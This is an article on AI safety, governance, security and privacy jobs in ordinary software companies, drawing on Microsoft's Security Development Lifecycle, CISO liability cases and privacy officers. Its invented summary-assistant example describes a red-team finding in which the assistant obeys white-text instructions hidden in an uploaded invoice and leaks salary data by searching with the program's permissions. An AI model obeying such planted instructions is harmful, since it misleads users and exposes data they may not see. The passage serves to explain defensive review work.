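# AI safety and governance jobs in ordinary software companies

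## What these jobs are and how a software release is decided

People in AI safety and governance jobs at ordinary software companies try to find and reduce the harm that their company's AI products may do. An ordinary software company sells software or runs an online service, and its main business is not training the most advanced AI models. Examples include makers of accounting packages, recruitment sites and hospital booking systems. Many now offer an AI assistant that drafts, searches or summarises, and they usually rent the model behind it from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

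Staff at a company that rents its AI model can rarely retrain it beyond light adjustment, and they cannot inspect what went into it. Their safety work therefore mostly means changing which model the company rents, the model's standing instructions, the data it receives, how its output is filtered, or whether the feature is switched on.

How a company staffs this work also depends on its size. Much of the public record comes from Microsoft, Google and Meta, which train advanced models and can afford whole departments for this work. Rismani and Moon (2023), citing earlier research in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, write that often only large technology companies have the money to hire responsible AI staff. Small and medium-sized firms use free guidance or hire consultants and auditors instead.

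### The jobs

Trust and safety specialists deal with people who abuse a service, such as fraudsters, spammers and harassers. They read reports from users, examine suspicious accounts, decide the hard cases and turn those decisions into an enforcement policy that moderators and software can apply. They also keep a record of cases and often ask engineers to improve detection.

The job of model risk manager comes from banking. A model risk manager keeps a list of every model the firm relies on, tests models that other people built, and writes a validation report on where each one works, where it fails and what limits its users should respect. The title is uncommon outside finance and insurance, but software vendors that sell to banks still receive questionnaires from their customers' model risk staff.

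A responsible AI engineer measures how an AI feature behaves, such as how often it invents facts or whether it serves speakers of one language worse than another. The engineer also builds the test sets, filters and monitors used to keep those measurements within bounds. Rismani and Moon distinguish the engineer, who builds tools to monitor problems such as bias, from a data scientist who evaluates models for fairness and transparency. In a small firm, one person may well do both jobs.

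AI governance leads run meetings and manage the paperwork that determines who must review what before a release. They keep a register of the company's AI systems, write its internal policies, follow the relevant laws and customer contracts, and name an owner for each risk. They also record decisions and write impact assessments, which are forecasts of whom a system might hurt and how.

An AI red teamer attacks the company's own product before an outsider does. Day to day, they try to get an assistant to reveal data, obey instructions hidden in a document, or produce material the company forbids. They give engineers a list of attacks that can be repeated, each rated for severity, and try again once the engineers think they have fixed the fault. Companies that need this for only a few weeks a year can hire an outside firm.

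These jobs are less distinct in practice than on paper. Rismani and Moon analysed 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022, interviewed 14 practitioners, and identified seven occupations: two kinds of researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. They searched for job titles related to ethics, responsible AI, fairness and transparency, so they probably missed most trust and safety staff and bank validators, and the advertisements all predate ChatGPT. *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), a report by the British technology industry's trade association, techUK, describes organisations that disagree about where responsible AI staff should sit, what authority they should have and how they should work with developers. An outsider therefore can't learn much about someone's power from their job title, and it is more useful to trace how a feature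 is released and see who can delay it.

### How a feature reaches customers

A feature usually starts with a product manager, the employee who sets a product's priorities and schedule. The product manager describes the customer's problem, argues for engineers' time and agrees a target with them, such as a fifth of customers using the feature every week by the end of the quarter. The engineers also have goals for speed, cost and reliability. These targets don't measure harm to anyone, so someone outside the team often has to raise the issue. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They attribute clashes over features and release dates partly to the different aims of ethics staff and product teams.

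Before a release, a company of any size will normally want three older kinds of review. Lawyers read the supplier's contract, the promises to customers and the marketing claims. Privacy staff ask what personal data the feature uses, for what purpose, how long the company keeps it and which outside firms receive it. Security staff work out who can reach which data and how an attacker might get in. A check on AI harms often begins as an addition to one of these reviews. Ahlawat and colleagues describe earlier research on "piggybacking", in which AI ethics staff add their own checklist to the existing privacy review. This is attractive because engineers already have to complete the privacy form and nobody has to argue for a new step.

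The product manager then collects the approvals and takes them to a launch meeting, where a senior product executive, or the founder in a small company, makes the final decision. There are usually more options than yes or no, because engineers can release a feature first to their own colleagues, then to a few willing customers, then to everybody, and can keep a switch that turns it off. A reviewer can therefore ask for something short of cancellation, such as a slower rollout, a feature that stays off until the customer chooses it, or a release that excludes hospitals.

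Many changes never reach the meeting. A company that updates its software several times a day will send only the larger changes to review, and the product manager or an engineer often decides which ones count as large. A new assistant will count, but rewording the model's instructions or moving to the supplier's latest model may not, although either could change what every customer sees.

### A scale of authority

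Specialists take part in these decisions with very different rights. Four levels cover most of the arrangements.

| Level | What the specialist may do | How the release can go ahead over an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Comment on a feature, if the specialist hears of it in time | The product manager ignores the comment |
| Mandatory review | Examine every feature of a certain kind and record a finding before release | The product manager reads the finding and accepts the risk |
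| Escalation | Take the disagreement to a more senior person or committee | That person or committee decides in favour of release |
| Stop power | Delay or block the release | A top executive openly overrules the specialist |

The levels differ mainly in who has to act. If a specialist can only advise, the feature ships even if the product manager does nothing. If the specialist has stop power, the feature is held until someone senior makes a decision and puts their name on it. Stop power is never absolute in a private company, because the chief executive can overrule anyone. Its value is probably mostly that it makes overruling the specialist visible and a little embarrassing.

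One person can hold several of these rights, but formal rights are an imperfect guide to influence. A trusted adviser who sees the first design may change more than a reviewer who has a veto but hears about the feature two days before launch. Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics staff with little formal power who rely on personal relationships with product teams. That can work well, but the staff can lose their influence when a supportive product manager changes jobs. Reporting lines also affect influence. techUK suggests that companies give responsible AI staff clear mandates and a direct line to the leadership, which would at least shorten the route for escalation.

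### An invented example: the summary assistant

An invented company of 300 people, for example, sells project-management software. Construction firms, a few hospitals and a bank's property department use the software to store contracts, budgets and staff notes. A product manager proposes an AI assistant that reads all the files in a project and writes a one-page summary. The company will rent the model, and the sales team wants to show the assistant at a customer conference in October.

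The AI governance lead is the first to review the assistant, in June, because anyone opening an account with a new AI supplier must complete a form for a mandatory review. The form shows that hospital files contain patients' names and that the supplier keeps whatever it receives for thirty days. The governance lead can demand a named owner for the assistant and a change to the supplier's contract, and can ask for the first release to exclude the hospitals.

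In August the responsible AI engineer compares the assistant's summaries with summaries people wrote from the same files. In projects with more than forty files, about one in twelve of the assistant's summaries leaves out a deadline. The engineer asks for every sentence to link to its source file and for large projects to show a warning. The engineer can only advise at this company, and the product manager accepts the links but rejects the warning because it looks ugly.

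In September, an outside red teamer finds a more serious problem. A contractor with access to only one folder asks the assistant for a summary and receives salary figures from a budget the contractor isn't allowed to open, because the assistant searches with the program's permissions instead of the reader's. The red teamer also uploads an invoice with a line of white text on a white background instructing the model to describe the invoice as approved, and the assistant follows the instruction.

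The trust and safety specialist considers how people could abuse the free trial. A scammer could open a trial account, upload stolen contracts and use the summaries to write convincing demands for payment. The specialist can ask the company to verify trial accounts before giving them access to the assistant. The specialist will see the first real cases only after release, in complaints.

The bank has a model risk manager, a job that doesn't exist at the software company. The manager wants test results and notice of any change of model, and can refuse to let the bank's staff switch the assistant on. Nobody on the software company's AI team can block the assistant in this way, although the manager can block it only for the bank.

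Suppose the red teamer reports the salary leak nine days before the conference. If the finding counts as advice, the product manager can schedule the repair for November and launch anyway. Under mandatory review, the product manager must sign a statement accepting the risk, and some refuse. Escalation takes the matter to the chief technology officer, who also hears from the sales team. If the finding carries stop power, the assistant stays off until engineers fix the leak.

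Which of these happens may depend on how the company classifies the leak. The head of security can block the release if the leak is classified as a security flaw, but a leak classified as an AI quality problem goes to the responsible AI engineer, who can only advise.

### Professions and the control of tasks

Sociologists have studied such contests for decades, mostly among doctors, lawyers and accountants. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) treats occupations as rivals for control of tasks, and calls that control jurisdiction. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on Abbott's work, gives the example of psychiatrists and social workers competing over the treatment of mental illness. In Abbott's view, occupations win such contests through abstract knowledge, which lets them redescribe a problem as their own, as medicine did with alcoholism and obesity. He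 holds that licences and codes of ethics do not win them, since beauticians have licences and estate agents have codes.

Security staff can recognise white text hidden in an invoice as an old kind of attack, in which a system mistakes data for commands, and propose standard remedies. Responsible AI staff will need ideas that apply as broadly if they want to keep their current tasks. Otherwise security, privacy and legal departments may take over those tasks, which would not necessarily be bad for customers.

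In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence by which they became professions. People begin to do the work full time. Training schools open and affiliate with universities. Practitioners form an association, where they argue about what the work is and who is fit to do it. They then seek legal protection for the title or the task and adopt a code of ethics. Newer occupations often depart from this order, which Wilensky attributes to struggles for power and status.

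AI governance has taken the early steps towards becoming a profession, with full-time posts, courses and certificates. It has no licence, but techUK lists several existing bodies that might one day act as its guarantor, including the computing societies ACM and BCS. The later steps may not follow, since Wilensky's main conclusion was that very few occupations would ever gain the authority of medicine or law.

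One reason is the kind of knowledge the work requires. Looking back on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) wrote that readers had mostly overlooked its most original idea. The idea was that knowledge is a weak basis for authority if it is so general that laymen share it, or so specific that someone can easily program it. AI safety work is vulnerable on both counts, since any manager can say that a product should be fair, and software can run a fixed checklist. Judging which of forty strange outputs points to a serious fault is a better basis for authority because it takes practice and some theory.

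Wilensky also studied data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, and concluded that bureaucracy may weaken professionals' ideal of service more than it threatens their autonomy. Expert independence may therefore not be enough to protect the public, because an employer can leave a specialist free to choose the tests while quietly narrowing their purpose.

All five jobs also differ from the classic picture of a profession in who controls the work. *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, by Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, defines professionalism as an arrangement in which the members of an occupation, rather than employers or customers, keep a high degree of control over how to define, perform and evaluate their work. A doctor in private practice comes close to this, but a responsible AI engineer has a manager who sets the goals, grades the results and can abolish the post. These jobs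 are more like those in the human resources or finance department of a large corporation, where professionals work inside a structure that others control.

Occupations in that position can still professionalize to some extent, though the result looks different from medicine. In *Towards corporate professionalization*, Muzio, Hodgson and colleagues found efforts to professionalize among project managers, management consultants and headhunters, whom scholars had tended to regard as unable or unwilling to do so. In *Organizational dominance and the rise of corporate professionalism*, Kirkpatrick, Muzio and colleagues (2023) traced two British associations of management consultants from 1956 to 2007, using about 4,000 pages of archives, press reports and ten interviews. Both associations first followed the model of the old professions, then abandoned it as the priorities of the large consulting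 firms shifted. In the corporate form of professionalism that emerges in such fields, companies as well as individuals can join the association, credentials certify competence at particular tasks, and employers help write the body of knowledge.

The parallel with consultants is loose, because consultants sell their expertise to clients, whereas AI governance staff work on their employer's products. If anything, this difference makes the problem worse, because an association that depends on employers for members and income has little reason to side with one member who blocks an employer's release.

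### Decoupling

An occupation can acquire titles, courses and a seat at the launch meeting while products ship much as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977) give the standard explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its departments, posts, programmes and policies) from the work its people do day to day. Organisations adopt many parts of that structure because they are considered proper in law, in public opinion and in the professions. These parts bring legitimacy and help to fend off claims of negligence, whether or not they improve the work.

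The formal structure eventually interferes with the work, as when a safety inspector holds up a shipment or a general rule does not fit a particular case. The organisation would lose legitimacy if it dropped the structure, so it keeps the structure but loosens its connection to daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely, avoid inspecting results and let people settle conflicts informally. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore the figures on cures. A software company's equivalent would be a dashboard that counts completed AI reviews but not the features that changed as a result.

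Hiring a professional can be part of the pattern, since it gives managers a respectable reason to stop asking questions. This can happen without cynicism. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence people place in such arrangements is not fraudulent and may draw out their best efforts. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good. They expect decoupling in organisations whose output is hard to judge, and safety work is hard to judge because its output is largely a set of bad events that did not happen.

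Ahlawat and colleagues apply the idea to AI ethics by asking separately whether a practice becomes established in a company and whether products change because of it. They found considerable decoupling between the two. A product that ships unchanged is little evidence of decoupling on its own, because the review may have found nothing wrong, or the engineers may have expected the reviewer's objection and designed around it months earlier. A separate kind of failure occurs when staff follow a policy exactly but the policy does not reduce the harm.

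A signed review form for the summary assistant therefore proves very little. An investigator would want the red teamer's original finding, the date the product manager received it, and the version released in October. They would then log in as the contractor and ask for a summary to see whether the salaries still appear.

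## Security: Microsoft's release checks and the liability of security chiefs

The head of security at the invented company could block the summary assistant, while the responsible AI engineer could only advise. Security staff have not always had that right. Microsoft is probably the best documented company to have granted it, because it published its rules and some of its results. Few ordinary software companies could spend what Microsoft spent, but a small firm could copy most of the rules.

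### The worms of 2001 and the halt in Windows development

Microsoft had security specialists before 2001, and they relied on persuasion. The Secure Windows Initiative, a team formed around 2000, trained developers and helped them review their code and designs. Michael Howard, one of its members, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but did not scale, because product teams kept asking the same basic questions. Howard and a colleague, David LeBlanc, put the answers in a book, *Writing Secure Code*, so they could spend their time on harder problems.

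Two worms then gave the specialists a commercial argument for security. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. Microsoft learned of Code Red on 13 July 2001, and within two weeks the worm had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Nimda followed in September. Howard remembers that some customers began to reconsider using Microsoft's web server.

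The first halt came late that year in .NET, Microsoft's new set of tools for building applications. Its security team had found some worrying bugs and asked Howard to look at them. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance at the time, told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that a team of between one and two thousand people then worked only on security until they thought the product was safe enough to ship.

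In December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and left him a copy of the book. Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, was already planning a company-wide programme. Gates announced it as Trustworthy Computing in a memo to all staff on 15 January 2002, and wrote that when staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." The Register printed the memo, but its writer suspected a publicity exercise. Gates had cited a change to the email program Outlook as a good example, and the writer replied that Microsoft had made that simple change only after years of public humiliation.

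The Windows division acted on the memo. In the last week of January, about four specialists trained 8,500 people in ten sessions. From 1 February, everyone who worked on Windows stopped ordinary development. They reviewed code, attacked their own product and looked for parts they could switch off. An individual developer had to sign off each file. By the end of March, they had decided which design changes they wanted and returned to normal development to make them.

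*Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that Gates told customers the effort had cost more than $100 million, mostly because of the pause. Microsoft also delayed its next server software and a test version of its SQL Server database, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*. The teams behind Office, SQL Server and several other products had their own pauses of one to two months.

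None of this gave the security staff the right to stop anything. Senior executives stopped the work, and Lipner told Stevenson that security would not have reached every development group without the executives' initiative.

### The stages of the Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft could not halt for two months before every release, so it turned the exercise into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner recalls how the security staff briefed senior leaders and got their authorisation. Microsoft says the SDL became mandatory policy in 2004.

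The mandate covered any software that would handle personal or sensitive data, connect to a network, or be used in an organisation. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives games for very young children as an example of exempt software. Howard said in Naraine's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (2005) that the mandate covered about 90 per cent of products.

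Microsoft's engineers took security training every year, and the company tracked attendance up to the vice-presidents. Lipner and Howard explain that even graduates who had studied security were more likely to know about cryptography than about the mistakes attackers exploit. One such mistake is the buffer overrun, in which a program accepts more data than it has reserved space for and the excess overwrites something else in memory.

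At the planning stage, the product team asked the central security team for an adviser, whom the company called the "security buddy". The adviser reviewed the product's plans and stayed with it until release. The adviser also told the team early which criteria it would have to meet, which avoided an argument between the two teams two days before launch.

Threat modelling came next, during design. For each component of the software, the team listed the assets to protect, every route by which someone could reach them, and how likely each route was to lead to harm. It then chose a countermeasure. For the summary assistant, the assets would have included the salary budget, and the routes would have included the assistant's own search. Someone would then probably have asked in June whose permissions the search used. Microsoft's central security team ranked threat modelling as the most valuable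 part of the SDL, and warned that bug counts understate its value because it prevents some bugs from being created.

The design stage also required that features most customers did not need stay off by default and that the rest run with as few privileges as possible.

As engineers wrote the code, they scanned it with tools for known kinds of mistake and tested it with malformed input to see what broke, a technique called fuzzing. Trained developers also reviewed the code. Once the product was functionally complete, the team held a "security push", a smaller version of the 2002 halt, which included code that nobody had changed for years.

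Lipner and Howard had a low opinion of penetration testing, in which specialists attack a finished product, as a way to make software secure. They argue that if such a test finds many flaws, the earlier stages have failed, and the team should go back to those stages as well as fix the flaws. The same criticism applies to the invented company, because its red teamer did not arrive until September.

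### Who could hold a release

The central security team carried out a Final Security Review before release, independently of the developers. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a later guide to the release stage, says a review took from a few days to six weeks. The adviser went through the threat models, the results from the tools and the postponed security bugs.

The reviewers also re-examined bugs that the product team had first labelled as security problems and then relabelled as harmless. The invented company had no such check, and the label on the salary leak decided who could act on it.

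A team that could not meet a requirement had to ask the adviser for an exception, preferably months before the review. The adviser granted it only if the overall risk was tolerable. At the end of the review, the adviser could certify the product outright or with a list of exceptions for the team to correct in the next release. If the team and the adviser could not agree, the adviser withheld approval and the product could not ship.

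The team then had to fix the problem or escalate. To escalate, the adviser and the team wrote a joint report describing the risk and the reason for the dispute, typically a business justification for breaking the rule. The report normally went to the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. A team that falsely claimed to be exempt, or shipped without the signature, failed immediately, and the same executives heard about it.

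On the scale of authority, this is stop power with a route for escalation. One adviser could hold a product, and only a senior executive could overrule the adviser. But Microsoft allowed test versions to reach the public before the final security review, although it required a privacy review first. Advisers could also compromise, and Lipner and Howard describe the review as more than a pass or fail test. Neither they nor the later guide gives the number of products advisers held or exceptions they refused, so it is hard to know how often advisers used this power.

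There is some evidence that the reviews changed a product, which counts against decoupling. Lipner and Howard report that the first reviews, in late 2002 and early 2003, had a significant effect on Windows Server 2003's default settings.

The process suited boxed software with a single release date. Mark Cartwright, a security manager at Microsoft, recalls in the company's anniversary collection that online services and faster development forced major changes to the severity standards, threat modelling and tools. Microsoft also added material on AI and later set up separate responsible AI reviews. Today Microsoft requires someone other than the author to review code before release, and automated checks run whenever a developer submits it. These checks cover small changes that are never discussed at a launch meeting. They are good at finding a password left in the code, but probably much worse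 at detecting that an assistant searches with the wrong permissions.

### Fewer bulletins, and how much they prove

Microsoft judged the results mainly by its security bulletins, which notify customers of flaws and supply the repair. It counted 40 bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server and 9 in the same period for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 78 per cent. Naraine gives 62 and 24 for the two systems, a fall of 61 per cent, without stating the period. The new web server had one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default.

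Lipner and Howard called these results encouraging but thought it too early to claim proof. Windows Server 2003 came after the training, the two-month halt, better tools, new default settings and a great deal of attention from Gates. Comparing two products cannot separate the effects of these changes, so it does not show whether the adviser's power to hold a release helped.

The number of known flaws also depends on how hard outsiders look. A newly released system has fewer users and may attract fewer attackers, so the newer product would look more secure than it was if customers adopted it more slowly. But more people were probably hunting for flaws in Windows by 2003, which would hide part of a real improvement. Microsoft also rated the Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively, because it had no formal severity scale when that system came out.

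Microsoft compared the number of flaws found in SQL Server and in Exchange, its email server, over equal periods before and after a security overhaul. Comparing a product with itself avoids some of the problems but adds another. People tend to find a product's easy flaws first, so the count might have fallen without the overhaul.

The number of bulletins also doesn't show the number of flaws, because one bulletin can cover several. In *What security push?*, a 2007 post from CERIAS, the security research centre at Purdue University, a former member of Microsoft's outside advisory board complained that bundled repairs hid how many flaws each bundle contained. One recent flaw closely resembled another that Microsoft had known about for years, and a second was yet another buffer overrun. The critic still wrote that the code's quality had "definitely improved". Given that concession and the size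 of the fall, the improvement was probably real, but nobody can say which part of the programme caused it.

Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack had expected this difficulty. A week after Gates's memo, they pointed out in *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to measure than speed or a list of features.

### The 2023 intrusion and the Secure Future Initiative

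In 2024 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had stopped making security a priority. The board was a panel of American officials and private experts, set up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* describes how hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

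The hackers had a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed the retirement. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers use it to open organisations' accounts too. When the Board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

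The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff spotted odd activity in a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, so customers on cheaper plans could not have set up the same alarm. Microsoft's pricing decision had weakened those customers' security, and a code review would not catch that kind of problem.

The Board concluded that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also admitted to the Board in November 2023 that a public statement it had made about the cause was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024. The Board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider prioritizing security work over new features until they had made substantial improvements, which is roughly what Gates had ordered in 2002.

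The SDL failed only in part. Its final review covered products before release, whereas retiring keys and watching for intruders are part of running a service. But a consumer key that opens business accounts is a design fault of the kind that threat modelling is meant to find. The Board also blamed a series of operational and strategic decisions that together gave security too low a priority. The 2002 halt had depended on top executives' attention, and a mandatory process did not sustain that attention for twenty years.

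Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, made security the company's top priority. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) equated the effort to 34,000 full-time engineers. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Overhauls Cybersecurity Strategy After Scathing CSRB Report* said that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on security milestones and that deputy security chiefs would work inside the product teams.

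Linking pay to security had some effect, at least for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The company's proxy statement of October 2024 shows that he asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received about $5.2 million, roughly half the formula amount. His total pay still rose to about $79 million because of stock awards. The commentary *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* also notes that Microsoft did not halt development of its main products this time, as it had in 2002.

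The latest figures are from July 2026. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login now protects 99.97 per cent of user-device pairs and that the company has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources. More than 99 per cent of full-time employees have completed the compulsory training. The deputy security chiefs and a central risk register are meant to make clear who is responsible for what.

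Removing public access closes a route for attackers, so that figure means more than a count of training courses. But these figures all measure work done, not whether a deputy security chief has ever delayed a product that a business unit wanted to ship. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* found it hard to tell from outside whether the initiative was working. Telling has since become harder, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

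### When the security consultants leave

Many software companies have no central security team and instead hire outside experts for a few weeks. In *Can security become a routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) followed one software development group during and after such work. Consultants tested the group's product, reported its vulnerabilities and gave the developers security training.

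The developers came to understand security better, but their routines did not change. They handled the reported vulnerabilities in an existing routine for stabilising the product, and security remained intangible when they developed new features. They agreed that something ought to change but defended the organisational structure that prevented it.

A likely explanation is that teams can treat a reported vulnerability like any other bug, with a description, a place in the queue and a point at which it is finished. Security work on a feature that nobody has written yet has none of these, so other work takes priority. Microsoft's process gave teams a security adviser at the planning stage and set a condition they had to meet before release.

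The study covered a single group, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, but it is evidence that lack of knowledge is not the only reason developers ship insecure software. Poller and colleagues conclude that security initiatives have to manage organisational change as well as supply expertise and tools. A company that hires an AI red team for a fortnight should expect a similar result. It will fix the attacks on the team's list, but its next feature may well have the same weakness.

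### The chief information security officer

Other companies created a senior post for security. In 1994 a group led from St Petersburg by Vladimir Levin broke into Citibank's cash management system and moved about $10 million out of customers' accounts. The bank recovered most of the money. In 1995 its parent company, Citicorp, hired Steve Katz, whom the profession generally regards as the first chief information security officer, or CISO. Katz later recalled that his job was to build a first-rate security department and to visit the bank's big customers and reassure them. These visits brought the kind of legitimacy that Meyer and Rowan describe.

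The occupation already had a certificate, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). Several computer security associations had founded a consortium, now called ISC2, in 1989, and it launched the certificate in 1994. Candidates must pass a broad exam, show five years of relevant paid work (a degree can replace one), accept a code of ethics and find a certified member to endorse them. Holders must keep studying to stay certified. AI governance certificates now follow parts of this model.

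These are several steps in Wilensky's sequence, but the CISSP is not a licence. A company may appoint a CISO who has never taken the exam, and the certificate gives its holder no power over a release. In many firms the CISO reports to the chief information officer, and security reviews can delay that officer's projects. Even so, by the 2020s prosecutors and regulators were beginning to treat security chiefs as personally responsible.

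### Joe Sullivan and Uber

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. In November 2016 he testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law and was investigating an earlier data breach at the company. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had found another serious security flaw. They had copied the data of about 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driving licence numbers.

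Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws and normally paid no more than $10,000. Sullivan's team had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the Commission. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, knew about the payment. His successor learned the full story only in 2017, then disclosed the breach and dismissed Sullivan.

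In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's proceedings and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. In May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting the argument that the agreements had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful.

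The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a crime from an agency that was investigating his employer, not of running weak defences or losing an argument about a product. Even so, because prosecutors never charged Kalanick, many security chiefs took the case as a sign that they alone would be blamed.

### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

The second case, involving Timothy Brown of SolarWinds, worried the profession more because nobody accused him of paying off hackers. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks and is much closer to an ordinary software company than Microsoft is. In 2020 it emerged that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's Orion product, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. Brown was then the company's head of information security and later took the title of CISO.

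The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, alleging that they had exaggerated the company's security and played down known risks. A security statement on the company's website described strong passwords and careful control of access, but much of the SEC's evidence came from internal messages and presentations, some of them Brown's own, that described serious weaknesses.

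In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, rejecting the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack and the theory that a law on internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity. The fraud claim over the website statement survived against both Brown and the company. In November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained and gave up the right to bring it again. No court found Brown liable, but he was a defendant in a federal fraud case for two years.

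### More authority, or only more exposure

Personal liability arguably strengthens the position of security staff within a company. The company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but a security chief who might face prosecution has a strong reason to refuse to endorse a misleading statement and to put the refusal in writing. Other executives know that this record may one day reach a court, which should make them more careful about overruling the security chief.

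Many security chiefs take the opposite view. They rarely control the budget or the launch date, so they may answer in court for risks that other people accepted. Some also argued, in support of Brown, that the SEC's case would punish candour. If a frank internal warning can become evidence against the person who wrote it, it is safest to write fewer warnings, and the product team and the board then learn less. The same worry would apply to an AI governance lead who writes impact assessments.

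These two cases favor the critics. Neither gave a security chief any new right to delay a product or to reach the board. Both depended on what a company told outsiders, so any extra leverage is mostly over disclosures and marketing claims. That leverage is still useful. If the sales team asks a responsible AI engineer to approve the sentence "our assistant respects all file permissions", the engineer now has a good reason to test it first. But this leverage would not have stopped the summary assistant from shipping without that sentence.

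New York's financial regulator has come closer to giving security chiefs authority to match their liability. Since 2017 it has required most of the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer (CISO), who must report to the board in writing at least once a year. Under amendments made in 2023, the CISO and the highest-ranking executive both sign an annual filing that either certifies that the company complied with the rules in all material respects or admits that it did not and explains how it will fix the problem. A CISO who refuses to sign the certification can't force the company to fix anything, but the chief executive has to deal with the refusal before the filing is due.

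## Privacy: chief privacy officers and data protection officers

While New York has security chiefs sign an annual filing, the European Union protects the independence of privacy staff. Since 2018, many companies that handle Europeans' data have had to appoint a data protection officer, and they may not tell the officer how to do the job or punish them for doing it. By 2018, American companies had been appointing chief privacy officers for about twenty years without any such protection. Researchers disagree about how much these officers change what companies do.

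### How privacy became a job

The management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven American companies for a book published in 1994. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) recounts that few of them paid any attention to privacy. Some had no policy on it, and others ignored theirs.

According to *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020), banks and health companies created the post of chief privacy officer in the 1990s, and other industries copied it over the next ten years. Internet firms began appointing chief privacy officers at the end of the 1990s. AllAdvantage, which paid people to look at advertisements while they browsed, appointed one in 1999.

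No general American law required companies to have a chief privacy officer. Congress had passed separate laws for health records, financial records and children's data, but most other companies only had to keep their own privacy promises. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission began to enforce those promises, using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A shop that promised never to sell its customers' addresses, and then sold them, could face a federal case. Companies therefore needed someone who knew both what the company had promised in its privacy policy and what its engineers had built. State laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches gave executives another reason to want such a person.

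Privacy officers founded an association in 2000, which became the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). It runs conferences, training and exams, so the occupation quickly took several of Wilensky's steps toward becoming a profession. In December 2018 Waldman found 47,164 people on LinkedIn who listed a senior or middle-ranking privacy post as their current job, though self-chosen titles are a rough measure.

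Lawyers got much of the new work. A 2014 IAPP survey found that six in ten privacy staff at large companies had law degrees. Companies still need other people to change the software to fulfill the promises that lawyers decide they can make.

### What a privacy engineer builds

That is the privacy engineer's job, which became a distinct occupation later than the privacy lawyer's. Carnegie Mellon University began a master's degree in privacy engineering in 2013, and ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and risk, now offers a certificate for privacy engineers.

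Automatic deletion is a typical task, and it is harder than it sounds. Suppose the invented company promises its hospitals that it will erase a project within thirty days after they press "delete". Removing the files from the main database is easy, but the summary assistant has made other copies. Its search index holds fragments of the files, its summaries include patients' names, and an error log may contain whole documents. Last week's backup contains all of this, and the outside supplier has its own copy.

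The engineer first lists every place where project data can end up and gives each kind of record an expiry date. Each copy also needs a label with the project it came from, because otherwise nobody can find it later. Every night, a program then deletes expired records and their labelled copies.

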